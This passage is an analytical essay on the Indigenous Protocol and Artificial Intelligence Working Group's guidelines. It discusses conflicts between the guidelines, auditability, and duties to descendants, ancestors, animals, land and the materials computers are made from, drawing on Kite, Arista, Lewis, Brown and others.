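The group's overall goal is to help knowledge pass between generations, but the seventh guideline also allows communities to restrict that knowledge. An app that tells a story when a child reaches the right bend in the river could teach more children than one elder, but it would also tell the story to every tourist who installed it. The agency could publish the forecast, put the names behind a community login, and leave the stories for people to tell in person. That would protect the stories, though children who have moved to the city might never hear them.

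Abdilla, Kelleher and colleagues faced a similar problem in an online incubator for Aboriginal researchers and professionals in Australia, described in *Out of the Black Box* (2021). They called the knowledge they could not share the "blackfella box" and imagined an automated check, "Proof of Aunty", that would require proof of cultural authority before anyone could see restricted material. But they had also agreed to prohibit black boxes, meaning systems whose workings people can't inspect. An outside auditor might have trouble telling the two kinds of box apart.

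Restrictions on sharing knowledge hindered one of their experiments. They turned a marriage system of the Murri, a group of peoples in Queensland and New South Wales, into a rule for choosing which algorithms to "breed" with each other, hoping to keep the population diverse. One version failed because the team could not set birth rates that kept the population stable. The knowledge needed to set them is women's business, and the only team member briefing the programmers was a man.

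O'Neale and colleagues see the same conflict between open-source practice and what is right for Māori communities. They cite the Kaitiakitanga Licence, named after the Māori concept of guardianship, as one way to handle it. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, uses the licence to share material under conditions instead of making it completely open or closed.

The working group gives no rule for settling such conflicts. It writes that the first guideline is "no less important or weighted higher than the last", so the agency can't make up for taking stories without permission by running its servers on clean power. Similarly, Bonnie Healy told the First Nations Information Governance Centre (2014) that "we cannot pick and choose" among the elements of OCAP, and Carroll and colleagues insist that data governance must address all four CARE principles.

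But when two guidelines conflict, an engineer can't tell which to follow, because they have equal standing. The fourth guideline comes closest to an answer. It lets a community decide by its own protocol, so in practice the community's decision settles the conflict. This works for the app, where elders can choose between reaching more children and limiting who hears the stories. It works less well if a story is about a lethal current and the people at risk belong to a different community downstream. The agency could perhaps publish a warning without the story, but it would still need someone's permission to use what it had learned, and the guidelines don't settle whether the neighbours' safety overrides a refusal.

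### Can anyone check compliance?

A developer could reasonably object that nobody can audit a system against these three pages. They contain no tests, thresholds or list of records to keep, and no organisation hears complaints. An agency could hold one meeting and call it a partnership. Some requirements are easy to check, such as whether the agency had permission before it recorded a story, or who controls the server. It is harder to check whether a model "understands" how people and fish depend on each other.

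Angie Abdilla, who co-organised the first workshop, shares some of this criticism. She and her colleagues call the 2020 work a good ethical starting point, but say it was not specific enough for software engineers. They devised a process that turns an insight into an Indigenous ethic, then into standards, protocols and finally code. One example came from kinship rules under which people avoid speaking directly to their in-laws or exchanging goods with them. The team thought these rules could inspire software that flags certain decisions for a qualified person to approve or refuse, instead of making them itself. They did not build a prototype. On the river, an equivalent rule would be that the model never recommends a dam release during spawning unless a named person signs off. An auditor could check the logs to see whether the rule was followed.

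The marriage experiment is less encouraging. In the first version, programmers at an outside laboratory had the marriage rules but left out death, so the population grew too large. They kept the "fittest" algorithms, several clans died out, and random newcomers replaced them. The results matched those of random selection. Abdilla and colleagues concluded that Indigenous knowledge has very little use outside its context, and that a comprehensive list of protocols is perhaps the wrong goal. The experiment is weak support for these conclusions because they had predicted the failure, report no figures, and had no version by Indigenous programmers for comparison. Leaving out death may simply have been a bad specification.

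O'Neale and colleagues offer ten guidelines that are easier to check than the Honolulu guidelines. They include writing tests, documenting code and assumptions, and tracking the problems that people report. But O'Neale and colleagues assume that organisations will keep commissioning algorithms, and they set aside the environmental impact of the hardware and the question of whether to build a particular system at all. Their guidelines are more precise partly because they leave out some of the hardest questions in the Honolulu guidelines. Even so, they don't want anyone to use their list as a checklist.

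The working group answers the objection by labelling the guidelines "v.1" and inviting changes to the text. It hopes that communities will use the guidelines as a starting point for their own, and that outside technologists will use them to open a conversation with those communities. This is a good answer to the complaint that the guidelines are incomplete, since a rule about winter stories belongs to one community and would make no sense in a document for everyone. It is less helpful to a developer who wants to know whether a system complies today, because almost anyone can claim to follow v.1 until a community writes its own version. The work of making the guidelines precise also falls on communities that, as the group says, tend to be small and widely dispersed.

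Principles worded in general terms can still become a standard. The First Nations Information Governance Centre, the steward of OCAP, says that OCAP is not "a doctrine or a prescription" and that each Nation will express it in its own way. The centre also says that OCAP has become the standard for research with First Nations. It runs courses on OCAP, but warns that completing one is not a licence or an endorsement of anyone's work. The seven guidelines have no comparable steward.

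### After version 1

The working group does not appear to have published a version 2 by late 2026. Abundant Intelligences, the research program that grew out of the workshops, lists Indigenous-centred design guidelines among its anticipated outcomes and has funding until February 2029. At its first residency, in May and June 2023, eleven residents considered how to turn their ideas into guidelines for people who build AI. But its *Montalvo Residency Report* lists no guidelines under outcomes, only five discussion topics, including how a language's structure shapes its culture. Sapignoli and Hudson's July 2026 survey of the field mentions only the original seven guidelines.

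No single community seems to have published its own edition either, though one could have written it and kept it private. Abdilla's incubator comes closest, since it adapted the Honolulu work to be specifically Aboriginal. Other rules have different origins. O'Neale and colleagues built theirs on existing principles for Māori data and algorithms. According to the University of Ottawa's *A new section on AI and digital in the Toolbox of Research*, Karine Gentelet and students developed the AI ethics section that a First Nations health and social services commission in Québec and Labrador has added to its research toolbox. The chiefs who passed the Assembly of First Nations' *Support for a First Nations Approach to Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also ordered a national strategy on AI and First Nations data, due by December 2026. All of these cover a whole people, region or country, so the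 community on the river would still have to write the rule about winter stories itself.

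## What do the participants say is owed to descendants and ancestors?

In "How to Build Anything Ethically", an essay in the Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group's collection, the Lakota artist Suzanne Kite writes that Lakota people look seven generations ahead when they make decisions. Lakota people say that someone who follows the ethical steps of protocol is doing something in a "Good Way", which for Kite includes providing for people born long after the decision. The working group didn't specify in its seven guidelines how far ahead a designer has to think.

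Kite wrote the essay in discussion with relatives, including a cousin, Corey Stover, who applies the principle to the earth's materials. Stover says Lakota people look ahead "to make sure Seven Generations is provided for through the Earth". When cutting willow poles for a sweat lodge, for example, Stover says builders should not take what can't grow back in a reasonable time, and sometimes they must look elsewhere "instead of decimating an entire family of willows". This rule is very strict when applied to computers, because the metal ore used to make them never grows back.

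Kite also applies the principle to the machines, and wants protocols that plan for "Seven Generations of AI into the future". This could refer to generations of machines or of people. If a generation lasts until the hardware needs replacing, say five years, seven of them take 35 years, within the lifetimes of many people who approved the first machine. If Kite means the AI that seven generations of people will live with, the plan has to cover well over a century. Stover's concern for the earth fits the longer reading better.

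In an essay about the workshops, Jason Edward Lewis asks a related question about devices: "Will they be there for our seventh-generation descendants?" He wants to know whether a device will be any use to those descendants, while Stover wants to be sure that making it hasn't used up what they need.

### Where Seven Generations comes from

People usually trace the seventh-generation principle to the Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, a confederacy originally made up of the Cayuga, Onondaga, Mohawk, Oneida and Seneca nations. Its founding law is the Great Law of Peace. In the Times Colonist's *Protecting our children seven generations ahead*, Oren Lyons, a Haudenosaunee chief and professor of American Studies, says a spiritual messenger called the Peacemaker ended a period of war about a thousand years ago and gave the nations this law. According to Lyons, the Peacemaker told their leaders, "Make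 your decisions on behalf of the seventh generation coming", because those generations are helpless.

The instruction to consider seven generations is hard to find in writing. According to *Rethinking 7 Generations* (2012), a post on the blog You Are Your Media, no available translation of the Great Law mentions seven generations. ShadowWiki's *Seven generations*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, says the Great Law also doesn't contain the popular saying that begins "In every deliberation, we must consider the impact on the seventh generation".

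Businesses helped spread the saying. The National Association of Scholars' *Seventh Generation Sustainability*, a sceptical essay, quotes a story that a Native American employee who "knew the words of the Great Law" suggested the name of the Vermont company Seventh Generation. In this version, the Great Law concerned "the next seven generations". Indigenous Corporate Training's *What is the Seventh Generation Principle?* complains that advertisers now use the principle to sell everything from dish soap to cars.

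The age of the principle is just as uncertain. Indigenous Corporate Training traces the first record of it to the writing of the Great Law, which people have dated to anywhere between 1142 and 1500. But World History Commons' *The Constitution of the Iroquois Nations* explains that the written text is a transcription of oral histories, so dates that early can only apply to the spoken law. They also can't establish the age of a sentence that is missing from the translations.

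Even so, the idea need not be a modern invention. *You Are Your Media* suggests that it existed as a shared oral ethic long before anyone transcribed the law, and may have reached us in a distorted form. In *Little Big Man* (2020), Doug George-Kanentiio quotes John Arthur Gibson's telling of the Great Law, in which its provisions pass down through the generations and last "as long as the earth exists", a longer horizon than seven generations. By 1992 a book on religion and the environment had quoted Audrey Shenandoah, an Onondaga clan mother, as saying that leaders must not cause "pain or harm or suffering seven generations in the future", and that individuals have the same duty. *We are responsible for seven generations, in my tradition* reproduces the passage. The evidence supports calling Seven Generations a Haudenosaunee teaching, but not quoting the slogan as the text of the Great Law.

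The differences in wording also affect what a leader should do. A leader who decides on behalf of the seventh generation could ask the second generation to accept hardship, for instance by leaving a valuable mine unopened, but one who has to consider all seven generations would need to weigh that hardship too. Shenandoah's version forbids harm, so a leader can comply by refusing a dangerous project, while Stover's requires people to provide for their descendants.

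Kite and Stover are Lakota and don't cite the Great Law. Kite relies on teachings within one family. Rose O'Leary, interviewed in *The 7th Generation Principle*, thinks many, if not most, of North America's Indigenous nations have some version of the principle. The dispute over the Haudenosaunee text therefore does little to weaken Kite's argument. Skawennati, a Mohawk artist at the first workshop, did write about the Great Law beforehand, but was interested in its system of consensus and wondered whether somebody could feed that to an AI.

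### Ancestors and aunties

For the Hawaiian historian Noelani Arista, obligations to descendants begin with ancestors. Arista's text for the first workshop is titled *I ka wā ma mua, ka wā ma hope*, a Hawaiian saying that Arista translates there as "The future is secured by the past" and, in a longer essay in the position paper, as "The future is made possible by the past".

Hawaiian has the largest written archive of any Indigenous language in North America, including chants, prayers, letters and newspapers. Hawaiians composed much of it orally and wrote it down after the printing press arrived in 1820. But introduced diseases killed many of the people who held customary knowledge, and colonial rule suppressed the language. Arista cites estimates that fewer than 300 native speakers remain. Students can now study in Hawaiian from preschool to a doctorate, but the Hawaiian used in schools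 differs markedly from that of the native speakers who taught Arista twenty years earlier.

Arista concludes that Hawaiians should put their ancestors' words back into use. These words carry mana (spiritual power and authority), which has "no expiration date", and speaking them again gives the mana a way to continue. Hawaiians should also protect the words, because incorrect knowledge spreads quickly in digital form. A chatbot trained on the archive could produce faultless Hawaiian and still fail the ancestors, for example by inventing a proverb or offering a prayer for the wrong occasion.

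Peter-Lucas Jones, a Māori broadcaster, grew up among a grandmother, great-aunts, uncles, aunts, and cousins who were like siblings. Jones said that Māori families now raise children with "a mum and a dad in a western context" and often live far from the places they are most connected to. He asked whether AI could simulate how those larger families connected and passed things on. One answer came from the first workshop, where participants imagined "holographic aunties" who would work with members of the community.

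Nobody specified how a virtual auntie would work. Besides storing information, a real aunt notices what a child is ready to hear and expects something of the child in return. The organisers' notes from the first day include a warning that a virtual relation has to do more than look like a loved one, and a question about how to model a relationship that is "not servant-like". Arista asks whether computer memory will replace elders and the relationships people formed by looking after knowledge together.

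Caroline Running Wolf, a Crow project manager who works on language revival, makes the best case for using software to help teach a language. Some languages have only a handful of fluent speakers left, all elderly, and having them teach beginners or translate single words for a dictionary wastes their time. Software could do that work. A hologram could teach the word for "river", while a living aunt would decide when to tell the story about it. But if the hologram were so convenient that children stopped visiting the aunt, it would weaken the connection it was built to repair.

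### Lewis's "Quartet"

In "Quartet", a sequence of poems with a short prose background, Lewis imagines a Hawaiian child who grows up with three AIs and wears them as jewellery made from kukui nuts. Each has a different design:

- **AKO-akamai** takes its initials from the Hawaiian terms for love of the land, responsibility and family. Its first assumption is abundance, and its first duty is to preserve that abundance for future generations.
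- **Aanissin** draws on the Blackfoot language, and treats past, present and future as a single whole.
- **Heʻe**, which means octopus, has eight mostly independent modules and translates what Aanissin perceives into something AKO-akamai can use.

AKO-akamai then suggests what the child should do. Like the child, the AIs have genealogies. Growing up with a particular child gradually makes each AI different from others built to the same template.

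Lewis's AI starts with the future, whereas many value-setting processes start with today's users and add the future as a constraint. An engineer would still have to turn "preserve abundance" into something measurable, perhaps by requiring that the child's fishing leave the stock no smaller than before. Taken literally, a first duty to preserve abundance would also require a hungry child to leave the last fish alone. Lewis softens this by having AKO-akamai suggest rather than command, but doesn't explain how the AI would weigh a present need against a future one.

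### Whose descendants?

No participant sets out the whole duty in one place, but together their texts give a fairly coherent account of it. A designer must act so that the descendants of a particular people can still live from a particular place, speak its language and hold its ceremonies. The designer also owes this to the ancestors who kept these alive. The organisers' notes mention accountability to "the past, present, and future of our communities", and Kite wants builders to ask at every step which humans and non-humans, past, present and future, their work affects.

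Good living standards would not be enough. Suppose that in 2200 the descendants are healthy and rich but live in a distant city and don't know a word of their language. By the participants' standard, their ancestors would have failed them, even though there might be nothing to regret under a theory that counts only well-being.

Impartial theories of ethics, such as classical utilitarianism, instead give a person born in 2200 the same weight as one born today, and a stranger's descendants the same weight as one's own. The best reason for this is that nobody chooses when or to whom to be born, and a poisoned river hurts a child just as much whoever the child's great-grandparents were. An impartial theorist can also ask why the duty should stop at seven generations. In practice it may not, because if each generation takes on the duty again, it extends one generation further each time.

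The best reason for a special duty to one's own descendants is that only particular people can hand down certain things. Only Hawaiian speakers can raise a child in Hawaiian, for example, while anyone can send food to a hungry child. If everyone chose projects by their total benefit to the world, saving a language with a few hundred native speakers would nearly always lose to helping millions of people. Whaanga repeats an estimate that at least half of the world's languages may face extinction by the end of this century, about three generations away.

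For Kite and Arista, the duty to ancestors and descendants comes from the relationship with them, so it would remain even if the community's effort did more good elsewhere. An impartial theorist could accept much of this, on the grounds that the world goes better when each community looks after its own heritage, but the duty would then lapse in such a case.

A duty to a people also avoids what philosophers call the non-identity problem. Opening a mine changes where people live and whom they meet, and therefore which children are born. Those alive in 2200 couldn't complain that the mine had made them worse off, because without it they would never have existed. But a people continues to exist whoever its members turn out to be, so the mine can harm it even if it makes no individual worse off. Impartial theories that compare total well-being also avoid the problem, because on these theories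 one future can be worse than another even if nobody in it has a complaint.

Favouring one's own can become unfair when it is built into a program. Ashley Cordes, a Coquille media scholar, suggests that a community's AI could base loan decisions on family lineage or volunteer hours instead of payment history. This could counter the bias of lenders who have preyed on Indigenous communities, but it could also disadvantage newcomers or people who lost touch with their families after being adopted as infants.

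The participants also consider outsiders. Kite extends builders' responsibilities to the communities near the mines and the people who make the devices, and the organisers asked how AI could help "all humans and non-humans" flourish. None of them explains what to do if a mine on a community's land would supply batteries that benefit millions of future strangers.

### A promise for 175 years

Seven generations span about 175 years, at 25 years each. Suppose a community stores recordings of its elders, and a model trained on them, on servers that each last five years. Over seven generations it will need about 35 servers and 34 transfers. If each transfer has a 99 per cent chance of preserving everything, the chance that all 34 succeed is about 71 per cent. At 95 per cent each, it falls to about 17 per cent. Extra copies improve the odds considerably if someone pays for and checks them.

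A designer could promise to store the recordings in a documented format that other programs can read, give the community copies under its own control, and set money aside for the first few transfers. Preserving the recordings after that would depend on people the designer will never meet, since no designer could honestly promise that the model will still run or the company will still exist in 2201.

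Hawaiʻi's experience over the past 175 years suggests that a community with a fixed budget might do better to spend less on servers and more on teachers. Hawaiians wrote down chants and histories in the nineteenth century, and Arista can still read them. Arista writes that the language is endangered in everyday speech but "thrives on the page". The writings survived, but Hawaiians nearly stopped passing on the knowledge needed to understand them.

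Michelle Lee Brown, the Basque scholar who helped to organise the workshops, points out that manufacturers plan for devices to become obsolete, yet give them casings that won't break down for decades or even centuries. The casings of 34 discarded servers might reach the seventh generation more reliably than anything the community had stored on them.

### What if descendants want something else?

Nobody in 1851 could have predicted what Hawaiians would want today, and today's designers are unlikely to be better at predicting what the seventh generation will want. Those descendants might find a holographic auntie absurd, or wish that nobody had recorded their ancestors. If so, a designer who claims to act for them may only be acting on present tastes.

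In the participants' texts, the duty to descendants is to leave them land, language and choice, so one can say what is owed without making a forecast. People who inherit a language can stop speaking it, but recovering one their grandparents lost takes great effort. Descendants can also dam a free-flowing river if they need to, but they may not be able to clean a poisoned one. Stover's rule about the willows similarly forbids taking what nobody can replace.

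The participants also have some evidence about what descendants want, because they are descendants themselves. Caroline Running Wolf and Arista call it a "lasting grief" to have to learn one's own language as if it were foreign. But this evidence is one-sided, because the organisers probably would not have invited someone who was content without the language.

Preserving a language can also conflict with leaving people a choice. The computer scientist Michael Running Wolf wrote a short story for the collection about a future, sovereign Hawaiʻi where every visitor has to use an AI guide. Hawaiian is safe there, but the state penalises the use of other languages in most public places and uses social credit scores to encourage respectful behaviour.

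Recordings and models also limit choice by fixing one version of a tradition. Kekuhi Kealiʻikanakaʻoleohaililani, a Hawaiian educator, told the workshop's interviewer that no grandmother tells a story exactly as she heard it, and that traditions never became traditions by staying the same. Descendants would therefore need to be able to add to, correct, and perhaps delete what they inherit. But if the seventh generation deleted the recordings, it would also silence the ancestors whose words Arista wants people to keep speaking.

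## What do they say is owed to animals, land and materials?

Corey Stover's rule against cutting too many willows protects the people who will need them later. In "How to Build Anything Ethically", from the Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group's collection, Suzanne Kite argues that builders also owe something to the plants, stones and animals they take from. Its central part, written with Stover and an aunt, Melita Stover Janis, compares building a computer with building a sweat lodge, a small dome of willow poles where Lakota people pray and purify themselves in steam from heated stones.

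Kite wants computer builders to be able to say they built a computer in a Good Way. People who build a lodge, which is also a tool, can be sure of this if they follow all of its many protocols. Kite isn't asking anyone to think of a computer as sacred. The essay concentrates on hardware because Kite believes nobody can make an ethical AI from unethically made parts.

### The steps for a lodge and a computer

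Before building a lodge, a person serves as Fire Keeper for someone else and keeps assisting others until a vision calls them to start their own practice. For building a computer, the apprenticeship would be study and consultation with a committee of knowledge keepers who understand computation, ethics and mining.

The builder then has to identify a need. A community might need a lodge for prayer, ceremony or medicine. Kite wants the computer to house an AI program in an object made in a Good Way. This reason explains how to build the computer but not why anyone needs it.

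Next, the builders work out who has a stake in the lodge and collect the materials, giving something valuable for each. They offer tobacco, or a piece of their hair if they have none, for the sixteen willows and even for the water. During construction they pray each time they cross two poles and tie them with coloured cloth. The poles support the lodge and form an eight-pointed star at the top, where Stover Janis says the spirits come in. Kite thinks the layout of a circuit could also have both a function and a meaning. Fire Keepers prepare the fire that heats the stones, and a computer builder would take similar care over the processor and memory.

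Inside the lodge, singers wake the spirits of the stones with tobacco, which Kite compares to starting a program. The songs correspond to algorithms, and water turning into steam to current turning into information that people can read. These comparisons give an engineer little to act on, but the last steps are practical again. People hold a feast for an object that has a spirit, so the builders would name the computer and tell everyone affected by it what they had built and why. When a lodge has served its purpose, its willow can burn and its stones can crumble into earth. The builders would have to make the computer easy to repair, reuse and recycle, and would stay responsible for it after it is retired.

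Kite turns the procedure into eleven questions:

1. Consultation: who are the elders and knowledge keepers for this protocol?
2. Stakeholders: which community members, human and non-human, past, present and future, does it affect?
3. Raw material: what does the process need?
4. Compensation: what do the stakeholders or the materials' owners receive, and how does that affect them?
5. Construction: which methods are ethical?
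6. Internal components: how do the parts need preparing?
7. Running the program: how can people carry out the protocol ethically?
8. Transforming: what changes during the process?
9. Welcoming: how can the builders finish in a way that is transparent to those affected?
10. Life cycle: how can people go on using the result ethically?
11. Death cycle: how can it end ethically?

Builders ask all eleven questions within each of eight "protocol streams", such as collecting the data, building the device, writing the coding language and overseeing the finished system, so one AI system needs 88 answers. The list does not include whether the computer is needed at all, although that question is a step in the lodge comparison. A team working only from the list would therefore not have to ask it.

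Kite was still presenting the procedure in November 2023, at a talk that O'Gorman (2023) announced in *How to Build Anything Ethically*. In a course exercise from the City University of New York, students apply the questions to AI or to something else people make. The essay is a proposal and does not describe a finished computer.

### Why the metal is a stakeholder

Technology companies count their board, shareholders, employees and consumers as stakeholders, while Kite writes that Indigenous communities count their extended circle of relations. For a computer, Kite lists the communities where the materials come from, the communities affected by transporting them, the people who design, build and use the device, "the raw materials themselves" and "the environment around them".

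Materials are included because of what Kite's family teaches about stones. Lakota people know the stones in a lodge as Grandmothers and Grandfathers, and Stover Janis says that a special stone spends its whole life looking for the person it is meant to reach. In the 2018 essay by Lewis and colleagues, Kite quotes a grandfather, Standing Cloud, who calls stones ancestors that see what happens in the world and speak through people to help them. Computers are made of materials from the same earth, so Kite concludes that anyone who forms a relationship with AI also forms one with the mines and the stones, whether or not the AI is itself a relation.

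Kite gives no separate reason for listing the surroundings, but an obvious one is that a company could handle every piece of ore with respect and still poison the stream beside the mine.

### Copper from one mine

Suppose a company wants copper for a computer, and the ore comes from an open-pit mine upstream of an Indigenous community. The company first has to trace the copper to that mine, which can be difficult if a smelter mixes ore from several places. It would then consult its committee of knowledge keepers, the community, the miners, and people who live along the road to the port.

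Kite doesn't say whether the community could refuse. The philosopher Kyle Whyte describes a stricter standard, free, prior and informed consent, as an example of a people's right to agree or object to actions that affect them. Whyte is writing mainly about scientific research (Whyte 2020, in *Sciences of Consent*). Kite's procedure would be weak without a similar standard, because lodge builders who find too few willows have to look elsewhere, while a company that only had to listen would never have to.

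Kite's first examples of what the company gives in return are fair wages for the humans and "the repair of the earth back to a healthy state" for the non-humans. Wages wouldn't reach neighbours who don't work at the mine, so the community would probably need something else, such as a share of the revenue. The compensation question also covers how a payment affects people. For example, a large sum paid to three families could divide a community of two hundred.

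Payment wouldn't settle what is owed to the land either. *Indigenous place-thought & agency amongst humans and non-humans* (Watts, 2013) quotes the Anishinaabe elder Fred Kelly as saying that Indigenous law doesn't allow anyone to sell any part of Grandmother Earth, because people are part of her. Kite's wording is less strict, since the compensation question mentions "owners of the raw materials".

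If the ore is 0.5 per cent copper, each kilogram of copper leaves 199 kilograms of crushed rock, which often makes acid when air and rain reach it. To repair the site, the company would have to seal this waste or treat the water, reshape the pit, replace the soil and bring back the plants and animals. The water could still need treatment after the company has closed, so the company would need to set the money aside before digging. Kite doesn't define "healthy", but the community could, for example by requiring that fish spawn in the stream again and that people can drink from it.

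Even then, the copper would be missing from the ground. In the longer term, Kite proposes developing computers that use no new material, and eventually no mined material.

### What could a company do now?

Kite warns that some of these ideas are not possible yet, that some need research, and that others need "a radical change" in how technology companies operate, but doesn't say which are which. The essay's details suggest how to sort them. Kite says builders "can start" with fair wages, and companies face no technical obstacle to consulting knowledge keepers, naming their stakeholders or selling devices that people can repair. Making a computer without newly mined materials would require research. Companies would have to change whom they serve to reverse what Kite calls the pyramid of compensation, in which people at the mine come last.

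Fair wages may belong in more than one group. Any company can start paying them now, but one that does so alone will have higher costs than its competitors. This is a good reason for the national and international regulation Kite also wants.

The step about materials is much easier on a small scale, because one can meet the hunter who supplied a deerskin but rarely the miner who supplied a gram of copper. Kite now directs an AI research centre at Bard College in New York State. According to the magazine Chronogram, Kite had the idea of connecting the centre with Stockbridge-Munsee hunters, whose people's territory once covered much of the surrounding region, by getting a deerskin from them.

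### The eel that refuses to teach

The Basque scholar Michelle Lee Brown writes about what people owe the European eel. *Txitxardin* is an old Basque name for its young. When the young eels became a product for large national and international markets, sellers called them *angula* instead, because they thought buyers would find the old name too hard to pronounce. Brown sees the new name as marking a break in people's relationship with the eels, which they overharvested for profit.

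Brown's response includes a design for a virtual-reality experience with an AI in the form of an Eel Elder. The player starts in murky water and meets other creatures, then usually the eel. If the player moves with the eel in the right way, it may offer a short piece of traditional knowledge, spoken only in Basque. The software selects a set of teachings based on the moon phase, the season, the player's part of the globe and the direction of their movements, then picks one at random.

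The eel doesn't appear when the moon is in the wrong phase for the season. A player who knows part of its song can tempt it closer by singing, but it only swims around them. If an experienced player lifts an arm to force the lesson to start, the eel shakes its head, clicks goodbye and leaves. A moon or globe may shimmer briefly as a hint to check the calendar. To finish, players ask with a hand motion and then have to close the session properly. If they simply quit, the eel may not appear next time, and they have to rebuild the relationship.

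Brown calls this "generative refusal". Most designers try to give users what they want when they want it, and would consider a tutor broken if it stayed silent until the next new moon. A relation has obligations and proper times that the other party has to learn. Brown's players learn this by being in the wrong place at the wrong time, which probably makes more of an impression than reading about it. They also have to remember the Basque words and look up their meaning outside the headset.

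Commercial games use some of the same techniques to keep people playing, such as offering rewards at certain hours and penalising players for breaking a streak. The Eel Elder has a different purpose, since it turns away players who are keen to continue, but a designer could easily copy the refusals without the relationship.

Brown also wants players to "actively care for eels", which they can only do outside the game, for instance by refusing to buy them. Brown reports no trials with players, so nobody knows whether playing the game would have that effect.

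The Eel Elder was only a design when the position paper appeared. Brown first imagined a physical biotech eel with saltwater hardware, which nobody was technically ready to build, and switched to virtual reality during the second workshop. *On non-human futures, instruments, and stories* (Kite and Brown, 2021) announced a public conversation for that November, which included a talk on the project. The Initiative for Indigenous Futures' speaker biography, *Michelle Lee Brown*, also describes the virtual-reality work as in progress.

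### Why would a maker owe anything to a mountain?

Neither Kite nor Brown writes out a formal argument, but their designs rely on something like this:

1. A being has moral standing because of its relationships, whatever it can think or feel.
2. Relationships in which beings depend on each other create obligations on both sides.
3. People who build computers depend on the stones, land, animals and communities that supply the materials.
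4. Those builders therefore owe them something.

Indigenous environmental thought often links dependence to obligation. Whyte and Cuomo (2020), in *Ethics of Caring in Environmental Ethics*, find this link in declarations by Indigenous gatherings from several continents. They quote the Anishinaabe scholar Deb McGregor, who says that water has duties to the rest of Creation and that people have no right to interfere with them. On this view, a mine that poisons a stream wrongs those who drink from it and also stops the water from fulfilling its duties to others.

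The claim that computer builders have a relationship with the mountain is easier to dispute. A company that buys copper from a trader may never have heard of the mountain, and could say that it only has a supply chain. Kite could answer that ignorance is no excuse, since someone who unknowingly buys a stolen bicycle owes something to an owner they have never met. But this comparison assumes that the mountain has rights, as the bicycle's owner does, and a critic could reject that assumption.

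In the essay with Lewis and colleagues, Kite says that a being can be a relation if it has "interiority", a term from the anthropologist Philippe Descola that includes mind, soul, feelings and the ability to dream. Lakota thought recognises interiority in rocks, trees, weather and weapons. Kite then declines to argue about which entities qualify, saying that such questions become irrelevant in Lakota thought.

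If obligations to stones depend on their having an inner life, Kite agrees with many Western philosophers that an inner life matters but disagrees with them about whether stones have one. If a relationship is enough to create obligations, the disagreement is about ethics and would remain even if everyone agreed that stones feel nothing.

### Relationship and sentience

Some philosophers think a being matters morally only if it is sentient, meaning it can have experiences that are good or bad for it, such as pleasure and pain. Peter Singer, for example, argues that a stone has no interests because it can't suffer. On this view, an animal's pain matters whichever animal it is and whether or not anyone loves it. People can also look for evidence of pain, such as an injured animal guarding its wound.

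Waldkoenig (2025), in *Nonlife, Ethics, and Earthly Relation*, criticises "extensionism", an approach that starts with humans and extends moral concern to other living things. It leaves out rocks, glaciers and clouds, which remain a backdrop or a resource. Waldkoenig prefers a relational ethics, but admits to supplying only the motivation for an ethics of the non-living, not its details. Kite supplies some details, and three cases show their implications.

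In the copper example, the two views agree on most of what the company should do. Someone who thinks stones feel nothing can still support fair wages, clean water and restored habitat for the sake of the people and animals nearby. The views differ on the tobacco and on whether the company should take no more copper than it needs, even if taking more would cause no suffering.

The difference is clearer on the Moon, where nothing can feel pain. Suppose robots mine it. On a sentience-based view, this could harm only beings elsewhere, such as people who love the sight of the Moon. But Fred Kelly calls the Moon a Grandmother. If moral standing comes from relationship, the mining company would owe her something, and would have to ask those who know the protocol what it was. Many people would find this hard to believe, but they might still hesitate to dig up the whole Moon for a small profit. Someone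 who thinks only experiences matter has to explain that hesitation by the digging's effects on humans or other sentient beings.

Because a sweat lodge uses buffalo hide, Kite says the builders must consider how the buffalo was killed and skinned, and make sure the ceremony released the animal's spirit in a Good Way. Kite also says that animals give themselves to people out of responsibility, under long-standing agreements.

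In Kite's account, a painless death isn't enough. A slaughterhouse that stunned every animal perfectly but treated them as units of production would break the agreement, and so would hunters who killed cleanly but left the carcasses to rot. Buffalo can suffer, so someone who bases moral concern on sentience would ask how much this one suffered and what it lost by dying. A ceremony changes neither unless it makes the hunter more careful. Some who hold this view would accept a painless death after a good life, while others would say that nobody needs the hide.

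Watts, who is Anishinaabe and Haudenosaunee, describes habitats as societies with treaties between species, and quotes Sharon Venne's statement that the buffalo, the wolves, the fish and the trees are all nations. If that is literally true, the buffalo have agreed to terms that people have to keep. The objection is that the buffalo never agreed to anything, so humans wrote both sides of the agreement. Such an agreement would still restrain hunters, but it couldn't justify the killing to the buffalo.

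If moral standing depends on a relationship with humans, a deep-sea fish that no community has ever seen or named seems to have none. A sentience-based view would protect that fish from a company mining the metal-rich rocks it lives among, provided it can suffer. Relationships with animals also vary by place. Watts notes that nations without access to the sea have no whale clans.

Watts's account suggests a reply. In it, non-humans have relationships and agreements with each other, so the fish already belongs to a society. Smith, a philosopher at Drexel University, reaches a similar position in *An Ecological Conception of Personhood*. For Smith, no being is born a person. Any kin can become one by taking part in practices that support responsible relations, and can later lose that status. These relations need not centre on humans. The company might not qualify as a person, but the fish might,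 through its part in life on the sea floor.

Protocol also covers how to start a relationship where none exists, including with animals that arrive in a new place. *Righting Names*, an essay on names and environmental justice, criticises the label "invasive species" because it usually comes from people outside Native communities and does not reflect Native ideas about relations. A newly arrived animal might damage a river and still be a being with whom people have to work out a relationship.

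These replies give the fish standing, but if everything is related to something, relationship no longer separates beings that have standing from those that don't. Nor can the company use it to judge how much the fish matters compared with the copper. Relationship works better for explaining who owes what to whom. People may owe every creature some restraint and owe much more to those they live with or take from, just as they owe honesty to strangers and daily care to their own children. Evidence of sentience could fill a remaining gap, because if the fish feels pain, the company has a reason to avoid hurting it even before anybody works out the protocol.

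### Are people only projecting?

According to Kite's family, stones want to help people, and animals give themselves to people who need hides. A sceptic could say that stones don't want anything, that buffalo don't make agreements, and that people who think otherwise are projecting their own wishes. This objection is strongest when a belief is convenient for the people who hold it, as these are.

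Watts writes "This is what happened" about the Haudenosaunee account in which Sky Woman falls to earth and lands on a turtle's back, and about a related Anishinaabe history. She rejects the idea that these are wishes or symbols. In her account, land is alive and thinks, and human thought derives from it. She argues that outsiders who treat such histories as useful metaphors keep for themselves the power to decide who has agency. Kite similarly writes that the spirits of non-humans "do not come from us or our imaginings".

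This won't persuade someone who doubts the histories, and Watts isn't trying to prove them to outsiders. But it does show that a company can't adopt the ethics as a metaphor and claim to have understood them, because a grandmother who is only a metaphor can't object to a mine.

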